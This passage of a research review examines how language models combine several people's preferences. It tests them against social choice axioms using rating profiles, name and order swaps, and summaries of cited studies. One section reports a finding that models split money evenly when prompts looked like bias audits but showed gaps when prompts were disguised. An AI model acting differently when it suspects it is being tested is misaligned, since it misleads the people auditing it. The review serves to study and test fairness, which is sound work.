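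On the 1,200 profiles where the two rules conflict, the models nearly always gave a single recommendation in response to the plain request (93.3% of the time for GPT, 96.1% for Qwen and 97.9% for Claude). When users retained authority, only one of the three models' 3,600 responses committed to an option. Nearly all the rest explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to pick an approach. When users delegated authority, the models always committed to an option.

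So these models can refer the question back to the people concerned, but they seldom do so without being told to. Their near-perfect compliance with the instruction to ask first is not very surprising, because the instruction almost fully describes that behaviour. The profiles without a conflict are more informative. Where both people had the same favourite, GPT committed to an option in every case, Claude in 98.5% and Qwen in 82.8%. There was nothing to trade off in these cases, so Qwen asked an unnecessary question about one time in six. Where the two people had different favourites but both rules chose the same option, GPT committed in only 1.0% of cases, Qwen in 20.3% and Claude in 65.3%. GPT's caution is hard to call a mistake, since some other reasonable rule might have chosen differently.

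### What the models chose

The next table covers the conflict profiles and counts only responses that committed to an option. Each cell gives the share of choices matching the additive rule, followed by the share matching least misery.

| | Invented ratings, plain request | Invented ratings, delegated | Film ratings, plain request | Film ratings, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% / 4.5% | 79.2% / 20.7% | 55.6% / 44.4% | 58.3% / 41.7% |
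| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% / 54.2% | 52.8% / 44.7% | 26.9% / 73.1% | 40.5% / 59.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% / 40.8% | 81.0% / 18.2% | 60.9% / 39.1% | 86.0% / 14.0% |

Under delegation, the models picked something other than the two rules' winners in 21 of 3,600 cases, so at least 99.4% of those choices were Pareto efficient. But the model a pair of people asks heavily affects which of two efficient options they get. With invented ratings and a plain request, GPT almost always maximised the total, while Claude more often protected the less satisfied person. All three models applied both rules perfectly when told to, so poor arithmetic cannot explain this difference.

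Du compared the same profiles under both instructions and found that the additive share was higher under the delegating prompt for Claude (by 8.5 points with invented ratings and 13.1 with film ratings) and Qwen (by 22.3 and 24.9 points). For GPT, it was 13.8 points lower with invented ratings and did not reliably change with film ratings. The delegating prompt also asked for an explanation, which may account for some of these shifts.

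Indirect evidence suggests that the length of an answer can affect which rule a model follows. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), where models decide which members of a group receive tasks, limits on answer length made the allocations more efficient and less fair. DeepSeek-V3's fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 under the tightest limit. Du's results do not fit this pattern neatly, because two of the three models moved towards the additive rule when asked for an explanation.

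The models' stated reasons are not reliable evidence of which rule they used. *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025) found that the explanations did not clearly correspond to the recommendations. Matching choices are not enough either, because a model could follow a single compromise rule that sometimes agrees with one of Du's rules and sometimes with the other. For example, a rule that multiplies the two ratings chooses an option rated 10 and 4 over one rated 6 and 6, by 40 to 36, as the additive rule does. If the 4 drops to 3, it chooses the option rated 6 and 6, by 36 to 30, as least misery does, although the additive rule still prefers the other option by 13 to 12. In the profile above, multiplying favors D over C, by 16 to 9.

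This possibility makes it hard to interpret the difference between invented and film ratings. GPT's additive share under a plain request was 40 points lower with films. GPT may have changed its rule, but a fixed compromise rule could also match the additive rule at different rates in the two sets, because random whole numbers from 0 to 10 produce different trade-offs from half-star film ratings. The differences between models are firmer evidence, because all three saw the same profiles. Having the model name its rule is one way to make the choice visible, as in *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), where a model selects among candidate rules inside a larger recommender system.

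### How much the choice varies

For 250 of the invented conflict profiles, Du ran the same abstract prompt twice and then presented the same ratings as a choice of restaurant and as a travel decision. The table gives the share of profiles for which the outcome changed:

| | Same prompt again | Restaurant wording | Travel wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.0% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
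| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 10.0% | 17.6% | 14.4% |

The first column is the repeat baseline. With the restaurant wording, choices changed more often than in the baseline, by 7.2 percentage points for GPT and 7.6 for Qwen. The 95% intervals run from about 1.6 to 12.8 points for GPT and from about 1.6 to 13.6 for Qwen, without adjusting for both comparisons using the same profiles. The travel wording gives GPT a similar excess of 6.8 points, while Qwen's excess of 4.4 could be chance. The evidence that wording matters is moderate, because these are six comparisons with no correction for multiple tests, but the effect could be substantial. If GPT is about as repeatable with the restaurant wording as with the abstract one, its 7.2-point excess corresponds to a typical shift of √0.072, or about 27 points, in the probability of choosing a given option.

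Claude's change rates under the new wordings differ from its baseline by −0.4 and 3.6 points, well within chance. But Du repeated only the abstract prompt. If Claude answers more consistently when choosing restaurants, this comparison could hide a real effect of the wording, as in the earlier case where a shift from 50% to 90% left the change rate at one half.

Claude's answers varied most, but less than they would have if it had chosen between the two rules at random. With invented ratings and a plain request, it picked the two rules' options 43.9% and 54.2% of the time. If it had drawn at random in those proportions for every profile, two runs would have disagreed about half the time, but they disagreed a fifth of the time. The same calculation for Qwen gives 48%, against an actual 10%. The particular ratings must therefore influence which option these models pick. A tester could look for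 the pattern by varying how much total satisfaction is lost when the less satisfied person gains.

### Why an unstable choice is a different fault from breaking an axiom

Imagine an aggregator that tosses a fair coin each time and applies the additive rule on heads and least misery on tails. For the profile above, it returns C or D, each half the time. It changes its answer on 50% of repeats, far more often than any model Du tested. Yet it is anonymous, because the voters' names on the ballots don't affect its probabilities. It is also neutral, because if the options are renamed, each keeps its probability under its new name. It never chooses A, B or E, and giving C a higher rating never lowers C's chance of winning.

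When the prompt names no rule, nobody can predict the outcome or say in advance which principle will decide it. Two couples with identical ratings may get different restaurants. The person holding the phone can also ask again until they get the answer they prefer, then show the others only that one. Naming a rule in the prompt removes this problem on small profiles, where Du's models applied both rules perfectly.

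The axioms also don't address changes in wording. Bachmann and colleagues treat a system as a social choice function for a fixed request, so a request about restaurants and a request about travel define two functions. Each can satisfy every axiom even if the two give different results for C and D. People may still object that their preferences should count in the same way in both settings, but that would require a rule that stays the same across requests, which the axioms don't demand.

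A perfectly stable aggregator can still violate an axiom. If it chose B for this profile every time, its repeat baseline would be zero, but it would violate Pareto efficiency on every run, because D is as good as B for the person asking and better for the companion.

The two faults can look alike in a test that compares single runs. If the companion raises C from 9 to 10, the coin-tossing aggregator will still choose C before the change and D after it a quarter of the time, although it does not violate monotonicity.

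Switching between acceptable rules breaks an axiom if the choice of rule depends on something that must not matter under that axiom. A model might add up the ratings when Ana has the strong preference, but protect the less satisfied person when Ben does. Each answer is defensible on its own, but Ana gets her way more often than Ben would with the same ratings, so the model violates anonymity.

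## Testing whether voters' names and identities change the result

A tester can check whether a model gives Ana's opinion more weight than Ben's by swapping the names on the ballots, keeping the ballots in place, and recording how often the winner changes and whose favourite benefits. The same test works for genders, ages and roles such as "manager" and "intern".

### A test with four friends

Dev joins Ana, Ben and Carla for dinner, and they cast these ballots:

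| Line | Name | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Thai | pizza | sushi |
| 2 | Carla | Thai | sushi | pizza |
| 3 | Ben | pizza | Thai | sushi |
| 4 | Dev | pizza | Thai | sushi |

Thai and pizza have two first places each, but Thai wins the Borda count by 6 points to 5 because Carla puts pizza last and nobody puts Thai last. The contest is close, so giving one person slightly more weight can change the winner.

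Suppose a model follows the Borda count but counts Dev's ballot three times, so pizza wins by 9 to 8. If the tester exchanges the names Ana and Ben, pizza wins again because Dev's name is still on a pizza ballot, so this test doesn't detect that the model lets Dev decide the result. Only two of the six possible exchanges among the four names (Dev with Ana and Dev with Carla) change the winner.

A more thorough test puts the four names on the four lines in all 24 possible orders, so each name appears on a Thai-first ballot in 12 orders and a pizza-first ballot in the other 12. If the model is anonymous and chooses Thai with probability p and pizza otherwise, each person gets their favourite with probability p in half of the orders and 1 − p in the other half, which averages to ½ whatever p is. The model that triples Dev's ballot picks Dev's favourite in all 24 orders. Each of the others gets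 their favourite only in the 8 orders where they share it with Dev.

Eight names can be arranged on eight lines in 40,320 ways, too many to run. The tester can instead rotate the names through the lines, so that each name appears on each line once in eight arrangements.

The same data can show whether men or women do better, but only if the test uses several men's and several women's names. With only these four names, the two men get their favourite 67% of the time on average and the two women 33%, although the model favours only Dev and treats Ben like the women. To test the effect of age, the tester can write an age beside each name and swap only the ages.

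In a group chat, the ballots are messages, and their wording can hint at who wrote them. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) notes that models can infer gender or age from pronouns and writing style as well as from names. Swapping the names tests only the effect of the name, because each message keeps its writing style. Hiding the names would also leave the style visible.

Giving one person's preferences slightly less weight may hardly matter for one dinner, but the effect can add up if the same person loses every week. Bachmann and colleagues discuss this under temporal fairness, which concerns whether a system systematically disregards someone over a series of decisions. A tester could keep the same four names through a long series of profiles and count how often each person gets their way.

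### Direct evidence from group recommendations

The experiment closest to this test is in Antonela Tommasel's *Fairness Matters*, a short paper from the 2024 RecSys conference on recommender systems. According to Waterschoot and colleagues, three language models recommended films to groups, with and without the members' sensitive attributes in the prompt, and Tommasel compared the results with those of the additive rule. The paper's abstract, in ACM RecSys' *Accepted Contributions*, reports that sensitive attributes such as gender affected what the models recommended to groups, but gives no figures.

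Neither comparison tests anonymity directly. If the recommendation changes once the prompt mentions that a member is a 60-year-old woman, the model may have given her ratings a different weight, or it may have used her age to guess which other films she would like. A departure from the additive rule doesn't show unequal weights either, because the least-misery rule also departs from it and treats all members alike. Tommasel's study is evidence that identity can affect a group recommendation, but not that one member's ratings count for more than another's. The study is also more than two years old, and the models have changed since.

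Waterschoot and colleagues' experiment can't show whether voters' names change the result, because they labelled group members with random identifiers such as "user_57749". Searches for work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that swaps names between voters while keeping the group's ballots fixed. One may exist in a neighbouring field, such as research on AI mediators or on assistants that several people share. For now, nobody can say with confidence how often current models violate anonymity.

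### Names on the people a model chooses or funds

Much more research tests the names of the people a model is judging. In an early study, *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 to hire people for 40 occupations. They used 320 first names that strongly suggest a race and gender, told the models that the candidates had similar education and experience, and shuffled the order of the names. When the list had one name from each of eight groups, GPT-3.5 chose white women's names most often in 28 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26. But when the models set salaries for candidates with identical biographies, they usually offered slightly less to those with women's names.

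Lukk (2026) tried to explain such contradictions in *FairFund-Bench*. He wrote 75 templates asking for money for medical bills, rent or education, and combined them with names suggesting four races and two genders to make 600 appeals. Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals together, and divided $10,000 among the people making them.

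The task changed the direction of the bias. When rating single appeals, the models scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind white claimants on average, and Black claimants did about as well as white ones. These effects are tiny, but an audit that used only ratings would have reached a different conclusion from one that used only rankings.

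The division of money depended on whether the prompt looked like a test. In the transparent version, the appeals in a prompt differed only in the names. In the disguised version, each name came with a different story, and Lukk rotated names and stories across prompts to separate their effects.

| | Transparent | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Equal splits when race varies (median model) | 100% | 2% |
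| Equal splits when gender varies (median model) | 100% | 28% |
| Average gap by race | $36 | $121 |
| Average gap by gender | $25 | $102 |

If four people share $10,000, a gap of $121 is about 5% of an even share. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the transparent prompts as audits, or that these prompts resembled bias tests in their training data. He also considers a more charitable explanation, that an equal split is the right answer when two appeals differ only in the name. But that principle should also apply when the comparison is less obvious.

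The rise in the gaps is weaker evidence of hidden bias than it looks, because some of the $121 may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap, ignoring its direction, so random variation alone will produce an average above zero. Such variation can't occur when models split equally, but there is plenty of room for it with the disguised prompts.

Lukk's results are still relevant to designing a test for voters. A prompt in which a man and a woman send identically worded messages in favour of different restaurants looks like an audit, and a model may respond more carefully than usual. The tester can vary the wording, add ordinary chat, and swap the names between separate prompts, so that no prompt contains both versions.

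### Why a biased judge of people may still count votes equally

In Nghiem and colleagues' experiment, the names belong to the options. A model that prefers a candidate called Emily to an equally qualified candidate called Jamal violates neutrality, because it treats two options differently. Anonymity concerns the people whose preferences the model combines, and these prompts contain no such people. Lukk's claimants are somewhat closer to voters, since each asks for money and presumably wants more of it. But they do not express views on a common decision, so the model has no disagreement to settle.

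A model can be biased in how it treats people, in how much weight it gives their preferences, or in both, and the two biases can favor different groups. For example, a model could prefer women as job candidates but give more weight to a man's choice of restaurant. It could also send more money to older people because they seem vulnerable, yet pay less attention to what they want.

*Whose Norms?* (2026) measures how often models allow someone to follow a personal preference in situations where cultural expectations also matter. The models gave younger people permission more often than older people in 90% of the comparisons across model settings. When a person in the scenario was older, the models' explanations focused more on respect and appropriate behaviour. Gender had a smaller effect. On average, the models gave permission most often when both people in the scenario were women, and least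 often when both were men. These decisions are closer to weighing votes than hiring decisions are, because the age belongs to someone with a preference. But the preference competes with a social norm instead of another person's ballot, so the result can't replace a test of anonymity, though it gives a reason to include age in one.

In elections with model voters, bias can enter through the ballots even if the count is fair. In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) had 748 people in groups of four discuss a survival exercise and elect a leader by ranked ballot. A fixed rule counted the votes. In some groups, members saw one another's names and genders, and in others they saw only animal aliases. The groups were balanced by gender and men did not perform significantly better at the task, but groups that could see names elected men 64% of the time. Language models then took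 the same people's roles, read the human discussions and voted. With names visible, Gemini's groups reproduced the human pattern, including its mistakes, while Claude's groups elected leaders who scored on average 2% below the best person available, compared with 15% for the human groups. The rule weighted every ballot equally, so these differences came from who stood for election and how the model voters ranked them.

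### The identity of the person asking

In a group chat, the person typing the request may also be one of the voters, and the model may know more about them than about the others. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user's identity affects a model's decisions about other people. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ranked four cases, such as candidates for an organ transplant, in each of 40 scenarios. The prompts described the user with one of 50 labels, including "Christian" and "union leader", or gave no identity. The label appeared either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives the model and users usually cannot see.

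Neumann and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In one transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did so. Only B and C switch order, so five of the six pairs match and τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

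Stating an identity shifted the models' rankings from those they gave without one, whether it appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. For five of the six models, the shift was larger with the system prompt. Unlike the user's message, the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", which may explain the difference. Neumann and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which reduced variation between runs but did not rule it out, so some of the shift could also be ordinary variation.

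The user in these scenarios has no ballot, so this evidence about voters is also indirect. A tester could easily test anonymity directly by swapping the labels "person asking" and "companion" in Du's profiles and keeping the ratings the same. A model that satisfies it should choose each option as often as before, while a model that favours its user would shift towards whatever the person asking now prefers.

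### A name and an allergy

Some personal details should change the result. If Ben is allergic to peanuts and the Thai restaurant cooks with them, the group should probably eat pizza. This doesn't conflict with anonymity, because the allergy is part of what Ben contributes to the decision. In the notation f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ), the allergy belongs inside Pᵢ with Ben's ranking, and his name is only the label i.

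The tester should therefore leave the allergy on its line when the names move. If "Ben is allergic to peanuts" follows Ben's name from line 3 to line 1, the profile now contains a person with a peanut allergy who ranks Thai first, and a new winner would prove nothing. To measure both effects, the tester can write four versions of the profile, with Ben's or Ana's name on line 3 and with or without the allergy. Here are invented results for the probability that the model chooses pizza:

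| Name on line 3 | No allergy | Peanut allergy on line 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 20% | 95% |
| Ana | 20% | 70% |

Without the allergy, swapping the names has no effect, so the model would pass a name-swapping test that left the allergy out. The allergy raises the chance of pizza by 75 percentage points when Ben has it, but by only 50 when Ana does. The model is right to respond to the allergy, but it violates anonymity by giving the same allergy less weight when Ana has it.

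Lukk's benchmark crosses names and facts in this way on a larger scale, and the facts affected the results far more than the names did. When dividing the money, models gave on average $469 more to people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people who had brought it on themselves, for example by quitting a job. Among people whose troubles came from something like heavy drinking, those who had begun to deal with the problem received $795 more. This design measures how much a fact affects a model's decisions, but the tester has to settle separately the moral question of whether past drinking should count against someone.

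A person's age is relevant to some group decisions but not others. It matters if a member is nine and the group is considering a horror film, but not if she is 60 and has already rated every restaurant. In *CFaiRLLM*, Deldjoo and di Noia (2024) criticise earlier studies for assuming bias whenever adding a sensitive attribute changes the recommendations, since the change may reflect the user's real preferences. Complete ballots remove most of this ambiguity. If all four friends have ranked all three restaurants, the model has no missing preferences to guess from a name or an age.

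Roles are harder to classify. The friend who is paying, or the one who knows the restaurants best, might deserve a larger say. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) similarly suggests that more experienced evaluators might deserve a larger say when developers combine feedback on an AI system. A tester should decide beforehand which roles may count for more, and tell the model. Otherwise, a model that favors a manager's preference may only be making a reasonable guess about how the group wants to decide.

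## Testing whether the order of voters changes the result

Removing names from a prompt does not make a model satisfy the anonymity axiom, because the ballots still appear in some order. If Ana, Carla, Ben and Dev become voters 1 to 4, swapping the ballots on lines 1 and 4 still swaps two voters' ballots, so it must not change the result. A model that gives extra weight to the first ballot breaks the axiom even if it has no information about who cast it. In practice, this advantage can also go to the same people repeatedly, because an alphabetical list always puts Ana first and a group chat puts whoever types fastest first.

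A spreadsheet gets the same Borda totals whatever order the ballots are in, but a language model processes ballots as a sequence, so their order can matter. *Unpacking the Bias of Large Language Models* (MIT News, 2025) describes two features that make this possible. Models often use a causal mask, which limits them to earlier words when they process each word, so the first ballot can affect how the model processes the second but not the reverse. Models also use positional encodings, which mark where each word stands. Either feature can lead a model to favour early or late ballots, though neither has to.

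### Rotating the voters

An order test moves whole lines, keeping each name attached to its ballot. The simplest scheme is a rotation. Every line moves up one place and the top line goes to the bottom, which gives four arrangements for four friends. The tester then plots how often the person in each position got their favourite. If the model is anonymous, the plot is flat apart from random variation. The order of the options within each ballot stays fixed, because models can react to that too.

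In the four friends' profile, Ana and Carla want Thai, Ben and Dev want pizza, and Thai wins the Borda count by 6 points to 5. Suppose the list starts in the order Ana, Carla, Ben, Dev, and a model follows the Borda count but counts the first ballot three times. The first person on the list then always gets their favourite:

| Position | Gets favourite, four rotations | Gets favourite, all 24 orders |
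|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | 50% | 33% |

For an anonymous model that always picks Thai or pizza, every figure would be 50%. The rotations show the advantage of position 1, but they also make position 3 look worse than positions 2 and 4, although the model treats all three alike. This happens because rotating a list doesn't change who follows whom, and here the person two places below whoever is listed first always wants the other restaurant. Trying all 24 orders removes the false difference. With larger groups, the tester can shuffle the list before rotating it, using a new shuffle for each profile.

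A model might also use position only when it has no other reason to choose. *Fragile Preferences* (2025), which studies the order of options, separates such tie-breaking from a real distortion of preferences. A tester can check for the same difference in the order of voters by comparing profiles where voters are almost evenly split with profiles where they clearly favor one option.

The test assumes that a ballot means the same thing wherever it appears in the order. "Same as Ana" makes no sense before Ana's message, and in a discussion even complete sentences can depend on what came before. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), Llama 3 70B ranked the arguments in a debate by strength. It generally did worse when the arguments were rearranged, even though the information about which argument attacked or supported which was preserved. A tester who wants to measure the effect of position alone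 should rotate self-contained ballots rather than raw chat messages.

### Speakers in the European Parliament

No study discussed here gives a model complete ballots and rotates their order, so the evidence on order is indirect. The most detailed evidence comes from debate summaries, where speakers compete for space. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, with about 25 speeches per debate.

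To test how well a summary represented each speaker, another model, Qwen3, read only the summary and extracted what it attributed to that person. BERTScore then measured how similar in meaning the extract was to the original speech. Speakers left out of the summary scored zero. Three people checked the extractions for 30 speakers and found them 96% accurate.

Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores of each model:

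logit(μ) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

Here μ is the expected score, logit(μ) is ln(μ/(1 − μ)), and x is the speaker's place in the debate, from near 0 for the first speaker to 1 for the last. A negative β₁ means that scores fall as speakers come later, and a positive β₂ means that the fall slows and may reverse towards the end. Putting x = 0, ½ and 1 into the fitted equations gives the predicted scores in the last three columns:

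| Model | β₁ | β₂ | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.41 | 3.31 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.82 | 2.04 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | −0.84 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 | −2.76 | 3.14 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | −1.83 | 2.13 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The two Claude models represent the first speakers best, while the two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, represent the last best and leave out many in the middle. Only GPT-5 shows no evidence of a dip in the middle, because its β₂ is not statistically significant. But its β₁ is significant, so it still represents later speakers somewhat less well.

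The speeches stayed in their real order, so this is weaker evidence than a test that rotated them. Parliamentary debates usually open with the people responsible for the proposal, and a good summary may give them more room. But all five models read the same debates, so the importance of the opening speeches cannot explain why Claude favours the start and Phi-4 the end.

Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect on the order bias. Cunningham and colleagues had more success with summarising in stages. In the two-level version, the model first summarises each speech separately under fixed headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then combines the summaries under each heading and merges the results into one text. For Claude Sonnet 4, the fitted scores become 0.38 for speakers at the start, 0.26 in the middle and 0.28 at the end. The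 gap between start and middle shrinks from 28 points to 12, partly because the first speakers get less coverage. For GPT-5, the fitted scores are almost the same throughout the speaking order.

A one-level version, which goes straight from the separate speech summaries to the final text, was less reliable. It did not significantly change the order bias of the Claude models. Judging by the coefficients, it made Phi-4's bias much worse, with a score of 0.55 for the last speaker and 0.08 for one in the middle. Splitting up the work does not always help, so anyone who uses this kind of procedure should test it on their own model.

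### Speakers' languages and parties

The same study found that the summaries were less faithful to speakers whose languages have less material online, although order mattered more than language. This gap remained when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Those translations may have lost information, since translators often worked through a third language. The similarity measure is also less dependable for rarer languages.

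Left-of-centre parties fared better than others in the Claude models' summaries, mainly because the summaries included more of what those parties' members said, rather than because they misrepresented the other parties. Phi-4 showed a similar tilt only when it summarised in stages, because its ordinary summaries left out too many speakers for any difference between parties to show.

Left-wing and right-wing speeches differ in content as well as speaker, so this tilt may reflect a preference for certain opinions. That would be a serious fault in a summary, but it would not violate anonymity. A tester could distinguish the two faults by keeping the speech the same and changing only the party label.

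### First articles and first speakers

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested the effect of order using 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, matched for length. Each set had one article in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against. Gemini 2.5 Flash received each set in all six possible orders and was asked to write a short neutral overview that represented all sides fairly.

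The overviews resembled whichever article came first more closely than the other two, with BERTScores 0.02 to 0.04 higher. The second and third positions did not differ. The effect is modest, since position explained between 4% and 7% of the variation in the scores. Position had no significant effect on two other measures, shared wording and factual consistency. Ma suggests that the model picks up the framing and vocabulary of the first article without copying its sentences. If so, an overview may include facts from all three sides but present them in the first side's terms.

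Order can also bias the result towards one group. Ma cites a 2024 study by Olabisi and Agrawal in which summaries of tweets sorted by dialect could favour whichever dialect came first. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models conflicting documents on controversial yes-or-no questions and also found that the order of the documents mattered.

Debates come closer to a group decision, because someone has to choose a side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite answers, and used each exchange in both orders so that neither answer would benefit from its position. The debaters wrote each round at the same time, so neither could respond to the other's argument in that round. Carro and colleagues chose this design because an earlier study had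 found that judges can favour the second speaker when debaters take turns, and being able to reply is an advantage separate from position on the page.

People who judge debates may favour the first speaker. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read model-written debates about detective stories and name the culprit. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories and never changed the speaking order within a story, so the gap may partly reflect which stories were easier to solve. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found model judges may favour a response because it comes first or second.

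When voters can hear one another, speaking order can change the votes as well as the count. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) put one strong model and two weaker ones through four rounds of discussion and took a majority vote on their final answers. When the strong model spoke last, it had less influence and the group got more questions wrong. A majority vote is anonymous, so the order effect came from how the models influenced one another before voting. This effect may fade in some discussions. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders of a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent, and found that the first speaker shifted attitudes in the early rounds but mostly not in the closing remarks.

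### A thousand comments without a trend

The main evidence against a general order effect comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of public comments. The researchers asked 1,000 Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarised the first 500 comments on each topic and then all 1,000. A smaller model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each comment. The scores varied along the list with no steady trend.

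This makes a large, steady advantage for early or late comments unlikely for these two models, but it doesn't rule out other patterns. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of 20 positions, so an advantage for only the first comment would shrink to a twentieth of its size. The comments also seem to have stayed in one order. If so, each position's score partly reflects the particular comment in that position.

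The scoring method can detect some unfairness. Comments from people who thought they held a minority view scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. When the researchers compared randomly chosen groups of comments, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002. A method can neglect minority views and still satisfy anonymity, since plurality voting also disregards the smaller side, whoever belongs to it.

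### What could reconcile these results

The choice of model matters, because the five models that summarised the same parliamentary debates showed different patterns. The task may also matter, since giving a verdict on a debate between two sides is different from summarising a parliamentary debate with about 25 speeches. But none of these experiments had the same model both summarise and judge the same material, so the effect of the task is conjecture.

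By contrast, researchers have tested whether the timing of a model's judgment matters. Psychologists distinguish between people who update their opinion after each piece of evidence and people who judge only at the end. Qiao and Lagnado suggest in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* that this difference may explain why studies of order in legal decisions disagree. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths made the same comparison for language models in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, a 2026 ICLR conference paper, and found that many models diverge from people. They also found stronger position biases in newer models than in their predecessors, so GPT-5's fairly even summaries are no reason to expect the problem to disappear. For group decisions, a tester could compare a model that names a favourite after every ballot with one that answers only after the last.

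There is some evidence that a third factor, the total length of the input, also matters. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, note that studies of long inputs have not consistently reproduced the earlier finding that models neglect the middle. They found that the bias changes as the input fills more of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in. They studied how well models use information in long inputs, so it is conjecture that the result carries over to weighing people's preferences.

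How order effects depend on the number and length of contributions is also conjecture. DeliberationBank varied the number of comments from 10 to 300 and found that summaries improved up to about 100 comments. But it tested for order effects only with 500 and 1,000 comments, so its results are weak evidence about groups of four. Ma's articles were 300 to 1,600 words long, but he did not compare long sets with short ones.

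Repetition could explain why DeliberationBank shows no trend. Among 1,000 short comments, most opinions probably occur throughout the list. If a model skips a comment in the middle, the summary may still include the same opinion from a comment near the top, so the skipped comment scores well. Cunningham and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because the summary has to attribute the point to the right speaker. A model could therefore neglect the middle of the list in both settings, and only Cunningham and colleagues' measure would show it.

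This neglect would do little harm when opinions are evenly spread through the list, but it could change the outcome when people who agree are listed together, as when a residents' association submits all its comments on the same afternoon. A tester can check for this by giving the model the same ballots in random order, with all the Thai supporters first, and with all the Thai supporters last. If Thai's win rate differs between the last two orders by more than the repeat baseline explains, the model is violating anonymity, even if random reordering has no detectable effect.

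## Testing whether the order and labels of options change the result

Neutrality requires a model to reach the same decision whether the prompt calls a Thai restaurant "Option A" or "Option C", and whether it lists the restaurant first or last. List position works like a name because it distinguishes the options without showing anyone's preferences.

### A test with three restaurants

Starting from the original ballots of Ana, Ben and Carla, the tester labels the restaurants Option A, Option B and Option C, writes the labels on every ballot in place of the names, and asks the model for a winner. The tester then assigns the labels differently, asks again, and translates each answer back into a restaurant. There are six ways to assign three labels. The table compares a model that follows the Borda count with one that always answers "Option A":

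| Option A | Option B | Option C | Borda count | Always "Option A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | pizza | sushi | A = Thai | A = Thai |
| Thai | sushi | pizza | A = Thai | A = Thai |
| pizza | Thai | sushi | B = Thai | A = pizza |
| sushi | Thai | pizza | B = Thai | A = sushi |
| pizza | sushi | Thai | C = Thai | A = pizza |
| sushi | pizza | Thai | C = Thai | A = sushi |

The second model gives the same label all six times, so it looks perfectly consistent until the labels are translated back into restaurants. Each restaurant then wins twice, even the sushi bar that all three friends rank last. The Borda model's answers are spread evenly over the three labels, but Thai wins every time. A tester who ran only the first row would find no difference between the two models.

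A real model is more likely to favor a label in some runs than in all of them. Suppose it answers "Option A" regardless of the ballots in 30% of runs and otherwise follows the Borda count. Across the six ways of assigning the labels, Thai wins 80% of the time and the other two restaurants win 10% each. The label "Option A" wins 53% of the time, compared with 33% if the model always followed the Borda count.

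If Option A always heads the list, this test can't show whether the letter A or the first position affects the model's choice. *PageRecall* (2026) describes the same problem in a system that answered 50 multiple-choice questions. The system chose D 22 times, about twice as often as expected, but D was also the last option. The tester can separate the two effects by shuffling the list independently of the labels. For three restaurants, there are 6 possible orders and 6 ways to assign the labels, which gives 36 prompts.

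The order of options can affect a model's choice even when their labels do not. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose among several images for each of 300 prompts. After the researchers replaced the images' letter labels with arbitrary two-character codes, the model still picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected if its choices were spread evenly across positions. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave open models up to 160 candidate answers per question. The models favoured early candidates more strongly as the list grew, even when the numbering ran backwards. A model given a long list of citizens' proposals may likewise favour those near the start.

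A ranked ballot such as "Thai, pizza, sushi" lists the options in order of preference, so reordering its entries would change the vote. The tester can instead reorder the list of candidates above the ballots, or the columns of a table of ratings.

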